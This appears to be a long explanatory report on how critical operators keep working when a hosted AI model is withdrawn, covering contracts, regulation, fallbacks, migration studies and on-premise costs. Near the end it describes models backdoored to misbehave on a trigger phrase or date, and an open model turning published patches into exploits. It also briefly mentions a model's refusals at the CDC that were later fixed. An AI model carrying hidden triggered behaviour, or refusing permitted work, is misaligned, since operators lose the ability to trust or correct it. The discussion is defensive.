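Cloud companies usually back their availability promises with service credits, which are discounts on future bills. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* promises 99.9% availability each month. In a 30-day month, AWS therefore owes nothing for the first 43.2 minutes of downtime.

| Availability in the month | Downtime in 30 days | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 99.0% to just under 99.9% | Over 43.2 minutes, up to 7.2 hours | 10% of the month's bill |
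| 95.0% to just under 99.0% | Over 7.2 hours, up to 36 hours | 25% |
| Under 95.0% | Over 36 hours | 100% |

Suppose a hospital group with 500 doctors pays $10,000 a month to run its note-taking tool on Bedrock. The tool fails for nineteen days within one 30-day billing month, as long as the public went without Fable 5. Availability is 36.7%, so the group can claim a $10,000 credit. AWS would owe the same amount after two days, because the credit stops growing after 36 hours.

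Suppose the tool saves each doctor 20 minutes per working day and a doctor's time is worth $120 an hour. The group loses $20,000 a day, or $260,000 over about 13 working days, and the credit covers 4% of that. These figures are illustrative, and doctors might make up some of the time in their evenings at no cost to the hospital. But the credit would cover the whole loss only if the tool saved each doctor less than a minute a day.

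If the model disappeared because of a government order, the hospital would probably get nothing. AWS excludes failures caused by factors outside its reasonable control or by its own suspension or termination of a customer. It does not mention government orders by name, but one that forced Anthropic to withdraw a model would almost certainly be outside AWS's control. OpenAI's agreement explicitly lists "governmental action" among the events for which neither side is liable.

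AWS's availability measure would create further problems. It counts only requests that fail with a particular error code, and only for models that are "available on Amazon Bedrock", which a withdrawn model arguably isn't. It also treats any five-minute period in which the customer sends no requests as 100% available. A hospital that switched off its broken tool would therefore record 100% availability for the rest of the outage.

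Google promises less for its own models. The *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, dated June 30, 2026, sets the target at 99.5%, which allows 3.6 hours of downtime in 30 days, and caps the credit at half the bill. For models that Google designates for shorter availability, the target is only 95%, which allows 36 hours. The previous version, the *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, dated May 19, did not have this exception. Customers must claim the credit within 30 days and supply logs of the failures. If they bought through a reseller, the credit goes to the reseller.

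Suing would not make up the difference. AWS accepts no liability for unavailability beyond the credits. The other three generally limit damages to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, which is $120,000 for this hospital, and exclude most indirect losses. Anthropic also excludes the cost of buying a substitute, which is probably the first expense a hospital would face. OpenAI lifts its limit for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, though either would be hard to prove.

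The providers have a reasonable defence. A company that earns $10,000 a month from a hospital can't afford to insure it against a $260,000 loss without charging much more. An operator that wants compensation on that scale would do better to buy insurance and check whether the policy covers government orders.

### Terms for government customers

Governments can write their own terms. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause, which Anthropic refused, bars a supplier from setting contractual limits stricter than the law. This protects the department from losing access for breaking a company's usage policy. The clause does not stop a model from refusing a request because of its training or require the supplier to sell the next version.

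In practice, the clause may leave room for some limits. OpenAI accepted a Pentagon contract that covers all lawful purposes, but its statement on the deal listed three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. These red lines add little if the law already forbids all three uses. If it does not, or if the law changes, OpenAI's ability to object will depend on the exact wording of the contract.

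In March 2026 the General Services Administration published a draft clause that would apply a similar rule to civilian agencies. The clause would let agencies use an AI system for any lawful government purpose, and it would restrict refusals based on the supplier's own policies. Read literally, such a clause might have covered the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked to fix those refusals without a clause of this kind.

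Federal contracts can also require an orderly handover. One standard clause obliges a contractor to help with the transition for up to 90 days after a contract expires, and another lets an agency extend services for up to six months. A private hospital could ask for the same terms, but a small one would probably not get them. These clauses bind only the company that signed the contract, which may be a reseller or an integrator. In that case, they work only if the company has obtained matching promises from the model's provider.

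Transition rights are also useless to a customer that leaves at once, as most civilian agencies did after Trump's February order.

### What the law adds for banks and essential services

The strongest rules apply to European finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires a bank that relies on an outside technology service for a critical or important function to have a documented and tested exit plan. The plan must cover the supplier's failure, a decline in quality and the end of the contract. The contract must include an adequate transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves elsewhere.

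This is far more than the published terms offer. Thirty days might be enough time to replace a simple drafting tool, but not a fraud-detection system that takes months to test. A European bank that wants to use a hosted model for an important function must therefore negotiate better terms or not use the model for that function. Even then, DORA cannot make an American supplier defy an order from its own government.

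DORA also lets the EU's financial supervisors oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Supervisors can therefore examine how AWS runs the data centres behind a bank's copy of Claude, but the list gives them no direct power over a decision by Anthropic to withdraw the model. Google and Microsoft also develop their own models, so oversight of them comes closer to covering both the model and its hosting.

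The supervisors can inspect a designated company, recommend changes and fine it if it refuses to cooperate. If a company ignores serious risks, national authorities can, as a last resort, tell banks to suspend their use of the service. A suspension might be justified, but it would be another way for a bank to lose access.

Britain has similar rules for "critical third parties", which took effect in January 2025. The Treasury can designate any supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, which could in principle include an AI developer. The rules apply only to designated companies, and a year later the Treasury had designated none. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee urged it to start designating major AI and cloud suppliers. Designating the cloud companies is more urgent, because so many British financial firms rely on the same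 few.

The EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law that each member state implements through its own legislation, requires hospitals, power companies and water suppliers to manage supply-chain risks and plan how to keep operating after a disruption. It also regulates cloud and data-centre companies. It does not list AI developers as a separate category, although one that sells a hosted model might count as a cloud provider. The directive requires a hospital to plan for losing access to its model but does not guarantee that access.

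The EU's Data Act helps customers who choose to leave a cloud supplier. Since September 2025, suppliers can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch, and they must normally complete the move within another thirty days. From January 2027, they can no longer charge for switching. The law defines cloud services broadly enough that it probably covers hosted models, but a customer who switches can take only its own data and settings, not the model's weights.

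### Could a third party hold the weights?

Companies that buy important software sometimes use escrow, in which they pay a third party to keep a copy of the source code and release it if the supplier goes bankrupt or abandons the product. The same could be done with a model's weights, but none of the four contracts provides for it, and no leading AI developer is publicly known to offer it. Storage is evidently not the main obstacle, since Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, though it did not promise customers a copy.

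Most hospitals could not do much with the weights anyway. They would need expensive hardware, the software that runs the model, and engineers who understand both. A cloud company that already hosts the model has all of these, so it would be more practical for that company to keep running the model for, say, six months after the developer fails or withdraws. The developer would have to license this in advance. Under current terms, however, AWS can end a customer's contract as soon as a partnership ends, and OpenAI can give written notice to cancel its licence for software installed on a customer's own machines, after which the customer must delete every copy.

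The parties would also have to agree on when to release the weights. Bankruptcy is easy to verify, but if a provider had cut off a customer for misuse, the escrow agent might have to hand a powerful model to someone the provider considered dangerous. Providers would also worry about theft, because every extra copy is another target and nobody can recall a stolen one.

Escrow would be weakest against a government order. An American escrow agent would have to obey the same order as the provider, and sending model weights to a hospital in Berlin would much more clearly count as an export than answering the hospital's prompts would. A copy already stored in Europe would be harder to block, but the provider might have needed a licence to send it there.

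Escrow is most promising for retired models. The provider no longer earns money from them, newer models have usually overtaken them, and a hospital might need the old version for only another year while it finishes testing the replacement. But the provider could meet that need more simply by agreeing to keep the old version running for paying customers.

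## How can an operator keep working when a hosted model is lost?

Contracts rarely guarantee access to a hosted model, so an operator that relies on one has to arrange its own fallback. It can get the same model through another cloud company, use another provider's model, run a smaller model on its own hardware, offer a reduced service without AI, or go back to manual work. The options later in this list generally work after more kinds of loss, but they do the work more slowly or less well.

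### Five fallbacks

| Fallback | Losses it survives | Losses it does not survive |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, another cloud | An outage or a closed account at one cloud company | Withdrawal or retirement by the provider; an order from the provider's government |
| Another provider's model | One provider's outage, cutoff, retirement or policy change | An order covering both providers; failure of a cloud or network they share |
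| Smaller local model | Any provider's decision; loss of the internet connection | A ban by the operator's own government; failure of its own hardware |
| Reduced service without AI | Any loss of AI | More work than the simpler system can handle |
| Manual work | Any loss of AI, and many computer failures | Too few staff, or staff who no longer know how |

Moving the same model to another cloud is the easiest switch, because most of the operator's prompts and test results still apply, but it protects against the fewest kinds of loss. It would not have helped customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026, and other hosts may lack spare capacity, as Windsurf found.

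With a second provider, an operator could have kept working through most of the cutoffs of 2025 and 2026, which involved one provider at a time. A second provider can also help when a model refuses a request, since providers block different requests. A local model gives more protection, as Hugging Face found after its break-in, but the operator needs suitable hardware and usually has to accept a less capable model.

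An operator can run a reduced service that does less and doesn't use AI. A hospital could return to ordinary dictation and postpone letters that can wait. A bank that lost its fraud model could apply fixed rules, such as holding every payment above a certain amount, and put up with more false alarms.

Returning to manual work takes extra staff time. Suppose a note-taking tool saves each of 500 doctors 20 minutes a day. Losing it adds about 167 hours of work a day, as much as 21 doctors working eight-hour shifts. If the hospital has used the saved time to book more patients, it will have to cancel appointments, even if every doctor can still write excellent notes.

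### What has to change along with the model

Sending a request to a different model takes only a few lines of code, but the software around the request may need much more work. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied thousands of open-source applications whose developers had replaced a retired model. Applications that only sent prompts needed a median of 6 new lines of code. Agents needed 63, and applications with fine-tuned models, trained further on the customer's own examples, needed 693. A customer usually has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new model. These figures probably understate the work of switching to another provider, because they leave out testing and only 8% of the applications made such a switch.

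After the Pentagon dispute, the research firm Gartner (2026) advised companies to put a gateway, a layer of software that can redirect requests, between their applications and the AI providers. This is sensible, but a gateway does not choose or test the replacement model. Only 3% of the migrations that Kim studied were in applications that already had such a layer, and 70% of those came after the old model had shut down, about the same share as in the other applications. Staying flexible may also mean giving up some performance. IDC argues that a provider can get better performance by developing a model and the software around it together.

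Agents are particularly sensitive to their harness, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four harnesses with four main models in more than 52,000 runs and found that the best harness depended on the model and the task. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research agent that groups can host themselves. Adding a second model from the same family required no changes to its harness, but a model from another family exposed two defects, one of which corrupted about 3% of tool names. An operator could easily miss a fault that rare in a short test and then encounter it during an emergency.

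The replacement may also need official approval. Anthropic's security clearance took 18 months, so a military customer needs to look for a second supplier before it loses access to the first. Staff must also change their habits, because they have learned to check for the old model's particular mistakes.

### How much performance does a switch cost?

Prompts written for one model can work badly on another. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, searched for the best prompt for each of several models on a set of programming problems. GPT-5 solved 99.39% of the problems with its own best prompt. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, solved 68.70% with GPT-5's prompt and 79.47% with its own. GPT-5's score fell by only 2.44 percentage points when it was given Llama's prompt.

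Other papers report better results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that moving optimised prompts between models lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4%. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 such transfers improved the new model's results at chess puzzles and 16 made them worse. The large loss in *PromptBridge* came from giving a strong model's prompt to a much weaker one, and *PMPO* (2025) also found that prompts optimised on large models often work less well on small ones. Falling back to a small local model is therefore likely to cause more trouble than switching between two leading providers.

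Output formats cause many of the failures. According to *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, instructions about meaning transfer reliably, but rules about the answer's structure need adapting. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how the search company Tursio had this problem when OpenAI retired the model it was using. With the old prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98% of the company's tests. GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%, partly because it returned answers that the software could not read. After the prompts were rewritten, GPT-4.1 passed 100%.

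A new model can score better on average than the old one and still make new errors. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, gave three OpenAI models 900 test questions, 50 times each. Upgrading from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average score for following instructions by 1.9 percentage points, but the new model did reliably worse on 8.3% of those questions.

A replacement model may follow instructions almost as well as the old one and still be much worse at the job. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) found that three models differed by only 0.7 to 3.3 points in how often they kept to an agent's instructions under pressure. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) found much larger differences in the share of tasks completed, which ranged from 4.3% to 21.1% across twelve models in the same harness.

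The most useful case for a critical operator is a migration at Verint, a company that sells customer-service software. Its question-answering system handled 5.3 million chats a month in six regions and ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was nearing retirement. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested eleven candidates that had already passed its privacy, legal and cost checks. It dropped two because they could not reliably produce the required format, and others for accuracy or speed. Human assessors graded 146 answers to find out how far the company could trust its automatic scoring.

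No single model met every need, so Verint chose one for most of the work and another for processing files. Casey and colleagues expected at least the same quality at lower cost, and found that the old prompt worked surprisingly well. A careful switch can therefore succeed, but Verint could plan its switch in advance, and a wrong answer to a customer-service agent is less dangerous than a wrong dose of medicine.

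### Switching in the middle of a task

In an emergency, the new model may have to continue a conversation that the old one began. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), from the British bank NatWest and University College London, tested this with nine models in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. They had one model conduct the early part of each conversation and another give the final answer. On a test of following instructions, switching changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points compared with using the second model throughout. Weak models often benefited from a strong model's earlier answers.

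*New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in agents working on longer tasks, such as planning a trip. A small model that took over from a larger one scored 28.6 on average with the full record of the larger model's work, but only 14.7 with a summary. When the larger model took over from the smaller one, it did better with a summary (29.9) than with the full record (23.7), because it tended to copy the smaller model's habits from the full record. An operator should probably give a weaker fallback model the complete record, then summarise the fallback's work before the main model takes over again. The study used small open-weight models on simulated tasks, so the operator should test this advice on its own system.

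### Why two providers can fail together

Google's target of 99.5% availability allows 0.5% downtime. At that rate, an operator with one provider would lose access for 43.8 hours a year. If the operator had two such providers and their failures were independent, both would be down 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year.

A single event can also disable both providers at once, which is called a common-cause failure. If such failures lasted 0.1% of the time, they would add 8.8 hours a year, leaving the operator without AI for about nine hours a year instead of 13 minutes, or 41 times as long. A third independent provider would cut the 13 minutes to about four seconds but would not reduce the 8.8 hours if the same event disabled it too. The operator would gain more by finding out what its providers have in common than by adding a third.

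The main and backup model suppliers may rely on the same cloud company, which is especially likely in British finance, where three cloud suppliers dominate. They may also be subject to the same government. The June order named only Anthropic's models, so a customer could have switched to OpenAI, but an order covering every American model above a certain level of ability would have cut off access to both. A European operator that wants protection against such an order needs a fallback outside American control.

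Both models can also fail together if their connections run through one network supplier, or if they depend on the same gateway or login system run by the operator. Customers switching away from one provider may overload the next.

Average downtime of 0.1% can mean a nine-hour outage every year or a nineteen-day cutoff about once every 52 years. A hospital could get through the nine-hour outage by saving its notes until the evening, but it would need a working substitute for the nineteen-day cutoff.

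### What Lockheed Martin's statement proves

Lockheed Martin, the American weapons maker, is the best-known company to have said publicly that it could do without a particular provider. On February 25, 2026, two days before the government broke with Anthropic, the Pentagon asked Lockheed and Boeing to assess their reliance on Claude (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Lockheed later said it expected "minimal impacts" because it was "not dependent on any single LLM vendor for any portion of our work" (O'Brien and Toropin, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, 2026).

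This is a stronger claim than having contracts with several providers, since "any portion" implies a substitute for every task. It is good evidence that the company had thought about the problem and did not expect a crisis. However, it is a prediction by a company with strong reasons to reassure its largest customer, and it includes no test results or switching times. Lockheed's suppliers might also have built Claude into their products. The statement also does not cover a failure that affects several providers at once, because a company that can do without any one provider may still depend on a cloud or government that they share.

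### Going back to ordinary automation or manual work

The most detailed official advice on working without AI covers operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes such as water treatment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published this advice as *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on December 3, 2025, with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. Under this voluntary guidance, operators should make sure that any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control, and set thresholds for when to do so. Their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI system.

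CISA also advises operators to ask suppliers whether a product works without a constant cloud connection, and to keep the ability to switch off AI features. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. An operator that follows this advice might lose useful analysis if the model becomes unavailable, but its pumps and safety systems should keep running.

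Manual control works only if staff still know how to do it. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the skills they need during an outage, but it gives no measurements. The federal agencies that dropped Claude in February offer little evidence of whether this happens, because many of their staff had learned their jobs before such tools existed and some could switch to another model.

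The danger probably grows as experienced staff leave. A doctor who wrote notes for twenty years may be slow without the tool but will manage, while a trainee who has only corrected AI drafts may never have learned what to listen for. Hospitals could have each doctor write some notes unaided every month, which would take a little time and show who needs help. CISA recommends that industrial staff practice checking AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or what they can see and hear.

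### How to run a fallback drill

A fallback protects an operator much less if the switch to it sometimes fails. In the example of two independent providers, both are down for only 13 minutes a year, but if the switch to the second fails one time in ten, the operator loses another 4.4 hours a year. An expired credential or a forgotten usage limit could cause the switch to fail.

The operator should begin testing away from real patients or equipment. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying past conversations through the fallback model to see where its answers are worse. Tursio built a set of 110 questions from real use, at three levels of difficulty, and reruns it on each new model. The operator should also decide beforehand how many errors it will tolerate and who may stop using the AI or bring it back.

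An operator can rehearse the loss by blocking the model's network connection during a quiet shift, with someone ready to restore it. The organisers should first measure how long staff take to notice, because software can hide the error. Kim found silent failures of this kind in about 8% of migrations. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. The organisers should also record how long the switch takes, how much work staff finish, and how many mistakes they make.

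A second drill should block both providers, so that staff have to use the reduced service or work by hand. An hour is enough to test the switch, but a backlog may not become a problem until a full shift or several days have passed. At least one scenario should involve a government order that cuts off access to the model. Ben Lipczynski, a security director at the software-support company Origina, points out in TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk* that organisations tend to associate resilience with cyberattacks and equipment failures. Engineers can reasonably wait for repairs during an outage, but after an order they may not know whether the model will return.

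The drill should include the return to normal, when staff have to enter handwritten notes and check what the fallback did. The operator should repeat it whenever the main model or the fallback changes, and make someone responsible for fixing whatever went wrong. Operators may not improve through experience alone. In Kim's study, the 85 projects that had been through at least two model retirements missed the deadline 73% of the time, as often in later retirements as in the first.

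## What does running a model on one's own hardware solve?

A hospital or power company that runs a model on its own hardware can keep using it after the developer closes the operator's account, goes out of business or obeys a foreign government's order to cut off access. Engineers call this on-premise deployment. The operator has to buy the machines and take over security work that the developer used to do, and it still depends on other companies for new versions and replacement chips.

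### What others can still withdraw

Open weights give the operator the most control. Amazon released a recent example, Ergo, on December 1, 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), the licence lets anyone run and modify the model without a fee, as long as they follow Amazon's acceptable use policy. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* has a similar condition and also requires users to obey trade laws. Neither Amazon nor Meta can delete the weights from a hospital's server, but a hospital that broke the conditions could lose the legal right to use them. The Chinese company Z.ai releases its GLM-5.2 model under the MIT licence, a standard licence with hardly any conditions.

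A hospital that rents Ergo from a hosting company has less protection against losing access than one that runs it on its own hardware. Any host whose corporate group takes in more than $20 million in a year needs a separate agreement with Amazon, so a hospital using such a host would still depend indirectly on the developer.

Developers of open models can also delay the next version or stop publishing weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A two-week delay would hardly matter to a hospital, but no customer could have made Z.ai publish the weights if it had decided not to.

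Some developers license closed models to run on the customer's premises. Google has offered an air-gapped version of Gemini, physically separated from outside networks, since August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Shirodkar (2025), the Google executive in charge of the product, explained that customers can buy the Nvidia machines it needs from Google or another seller. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada also license models for private use.

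A customer does not necessarily control a machine in its own building. Google sells a connected version of its system that runs on "Google-managed hardware installed in your data center", according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*, and even the air-gapped version is "fully managed". A buyer should therefore ask who manages the system, whether it needs a licence renewal to keep running, and what happens if Google's staff stop coming.

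Military and intelligence customers often use a third arrangement, in which a cloud company runs the model in a classified data centre. The Pentagon's copies of Claude run this way. Anthropic cannot shut them off, but the cloud company presumably could.

| | Licence | New versions | Support | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | May end if the operator breaks the conditions | Developer can delay or stop them | Operator's own staff, or a firm it hires | Operator owns them and must replace them |
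| Closed model on the premises | Developer can end it as the contract allows | Developer decides | Developer or its partner | Customer or developer, depending on the deal |
| Classified cloud | Developer can end it as the contract allows | Developer decides, and the customer approves | Cloud company and contractors | Cloud company owns them |

In all three arrangements, someone has to replace chips that fail. Nvidia is an American company, so the Commerce Department could stop its sales to a European utility with an is-informed letter, as it has done with buyers in China. The utility's existing machines would keep running but become harder to repair every year. The utility could keep spare parts, though a spare server of this kind is expensive.

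### Who already does this

Several public bodies have chosen air-gapped or on-premise Gemini. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singaporean agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early adopters. The agencies include the defence ministry's Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which serves the police and emergency services. The US government has approved Google's air-gapped system for Secret and Top Secret work, according to Techzine's *Google brings Gemini to on-premises data centers with Distributed Cloud*. These announcements show that cautious organisations accept the arrangement, but they include no results, and early adopters may only be running trials.

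The Pentagon's use of Claude is a better test, because the model kept working for months after the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out. Hugging Face reported that it finished analyzing the July break-in to its systems within hours, using GLM-5.2 on its own hardware.

### How large a machine?

The size of a model's file depends on how many parameters it has and how many bits the developer uses to store each one. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take up 550 gigabytes at four bits (half a byte) each. *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the smallest official file is 626 gigabytes. It is probably larger because Amazon stores some parts of the model more precisely.

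Ergo uses only 55 billion of its parameters to produce each token. This makes it faster, but the server still has to hold all the model's parameters in memory, because producing the next token may require different ones. The server also needs working memory for every request in progress, and long patient records take up more of it than short questions.

The instructions for running Ergo start with a server containing eight of Nvidia's H200 or B200 chips, which costs $400,000 to $500,000. Eight H200 chips have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. The model's weights fill a little over half of that, which leaves about 500 gigabytes for all the users' requests. Eight B200 chips leave more room, with roughly 1,440 gigabytes in total.

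Speed is harder to predict. Amazon advertises more than 400 tokens a second for Ergo, but that figure is for Amazon's own chips. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), said it was unclear how easy the model would initially be to run elsewhere. Before buying a server, an operator should rent one of the same type and test the model on its own work.

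### What it costs at low and high use

Suppose the hospital group with 500 doctors uses Ergo to write its notes. Each doctor sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, so the group needs 2.5 million notes a year. If each note takes 4,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the group uses 12.5 billion tokens a year. Amazon's API charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, so the annual bill is $17,500.

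As an example of high use, suppose a bank has automated agents that run day and night and use twenty times as many tokens as the hospital group, in the same proportions. The bank buys a second server in case the first fails, and employs three engineers so that one is always on call. The hospital group has one server and one engineer. Each server costs $450,000, lasts four years and uses 18 kilowatts, including cooling. Electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, and each engineer costs $200,000 a year.

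| Yearly cost | Hospital group (low use) | Bank (high use) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 12.5 billion | 250 billion |
| Servers | $112,500 | $225,000 |
| Electricity and cooling | $24,000 | $48,000 |
| Engineers | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| **Total on own hardware** | **$336,500** | **$873,000** |
| **Same tokens through the API** | **$17,500** | **$350,000** |

The hospital group would pay about 19 times as much to run the model itself as to use a hosted service, and the bank about two and a half times as much. Staff are the largest expense for both. The hospital group could save money by sharing engineers with other hospitals, and it might need to, because a single engineer would have no cover during her holiday.

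The bank would break even at about 620 billion tokens a year, or nearly 20,000 a second around the clock. Its 16 chips might be fast enough. In SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200*, one H200 processed 3,310 tokens a second, with each user receiving 38 a second. At that rate, the bank's chips would process about 53,000 a second. But that test used a much smaller model and a steady supply of requests. Gupta cites a test of Ergo on a rented server with eight H200 chips, in which running the model privately cost about twice Amazon's price. Hosting companies can charge so little because they fill their machines with many customers' work.

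The hospital's server is a poor buy as insurance against losing access. In the earlier example, the group paid $120,000 a year for its hosted tool and lost $260,000 when it was cut off for nineteen days. Owning the hardware costs $216,500 a year more than that tool, so it would pay for itself only if such a cutoff happened about every fourteen months. The calculation would be very different for a system whose loss could kill patients, or for an intelligence agency that cannot legally send its data to an outside company.

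Cheaper arrangements may be enough for notes. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter needs about 35 gigabytes of memory and fits on a single H200. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the best models within a year. The hospital could also pay a company to run an open-weight model and keep its own copy of the weights on a disk, which would add very little to the cost. Two days after Ergo's release, the price index *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine companies offering it, some for slightly less than Amazon. In a widespread cutoff, though, everyone affected would be looking for spare machines at once.

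### How far behind are open-weight models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. He took the best open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which compares models from different years on one scale, and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

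Ergo was the best American model, with 323 points. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 177 days earlier. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 on the government's orders in June, so an American operator can now download a model that scores about as well as the one it lost then.

The gap measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. An average over a longer period is steadier. Edwards and Emberson (2026) calculated one for January to May 2026 in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, using Epoch's index, which combines the results of many tests.

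The gap may be wider in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026) made a similar comparison in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an Epoch index of security skills. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. They published this on October 16, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, so the gap could already be smaller.

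Government testers reached slightly lower figures. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the security skills of GLM-5.2, which came out in June, matched those of a closed model released four months earlier. Its overall ability matched that of a closed model released six months earlier.

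All these figures may make open models look better than they are, because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten on private ones. The scores that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo show the same pattern. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, Kimi scored 77.9 and Ergo 74.2, both ahead of the closed Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3. On private programming tasks from Amazon's own businesses, Opus scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. Ergo's lead over Kimi on the private tasks is weak evidence, because Amazon had an incentive to choose tasks that suited Ergo, but it had no such incentive to make Opus look good.

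### When the gap matters to an operator

In ordinary office work, users may hardly notice the gap between open and closed models. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, Amazon reports scores of 89.0 for Kimi, 90.8 for Opus 5.5 and 86.2 for Ergo. On Amazon's longest programming tasks, Opus scored 60.1, Ergo 20.5 and Kimi 13.1. A hospital could use any of the three to summarise a letter, but a bank that wants an agent to rebuild its payment software would give up a lot by avoiding closed models.

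Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open and closed models can both do tasks that take a person less than about eight hours, and that open models learn to do longer tasks about four months after closed models. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so its estimate may be a little optimistic. The estimate also comes from tests in which a model counts as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time, and few operators of critical systems would accept that success rate without checking the work.

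Careful operators already use models that are months old. If a hospital takes six months to approve a new version, it will be six months behind the best models when it starts using that version. A three-month gap between open and closed models would then matter less than the hospital's own approval process. The hospital only needs the open model to be good enough for the job, and it can check this with its own recordings and doctors.

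Security teams are less free to rely on an open model alone, because attackers may be using the latest tools. An open model might miss flaws that a better model would find. But open models refuse fewer requests, so a security team has good reason to keep both an open model and a better one.

### The work that moves to the operator

The provider of a hosted model keeps its own servers and software secure. An operator that runs a model on its own hardware has to install every security update for the chips' drivers, the operating system and the program that runs the model, and it has less time to do so than it used to. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000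 each. Popular programs for running open models are also open source, so attackers can study their fixes in the same way.

The extra work of running one's own model comes at a bad time. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a flood of serious software flaws in October 2026 that strained the people who respond to attacks. An air gap makes a server much harder to attack from outside, but it also delays updates, because someone has to check each one and carry it in by hand.

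The protection a model's weights need depends on the model. If anyone can download the weights, theft is not a concern, but an intruder could replace the file with an altered copy. The operator can detect this by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the one the developer published. If the operator has trained the model further on its own records, the weights may contain traces of patients' or customers' data and need the same protection as the records themselves. A developer that licenses a closed model will probably insist on strict protection, because a thief could run the model indefinitely.

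The operator also has to look for hidden behaviour. Someone could train a model to write insecure code or give false answers only when its input contains a particular phrase or date, which ordinary tests would probably miss. Having the weights helps somewhat, because the operator can run as many tests as it likes on a copy that never changes, and specialists can examine the model's internal workings. Still, nobody has a reliable way to prove that a model has no hidden behaviour. The operator can limit the damage by keeping the model off the internet, giving it few permissions and having a person or another program check its output.

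Open models also tend to have weaker safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in a test by SaferAI, a nonprofit. A hospital that installs such a model needs its own filters and records of who asked for what, or an employee could use the hospital's server to plan an attack unnoticed.

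### Relying on Chinese models

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A utility that downloads Kimi to avoid depending on an American provider might then face objections from its own government over the model's origin.

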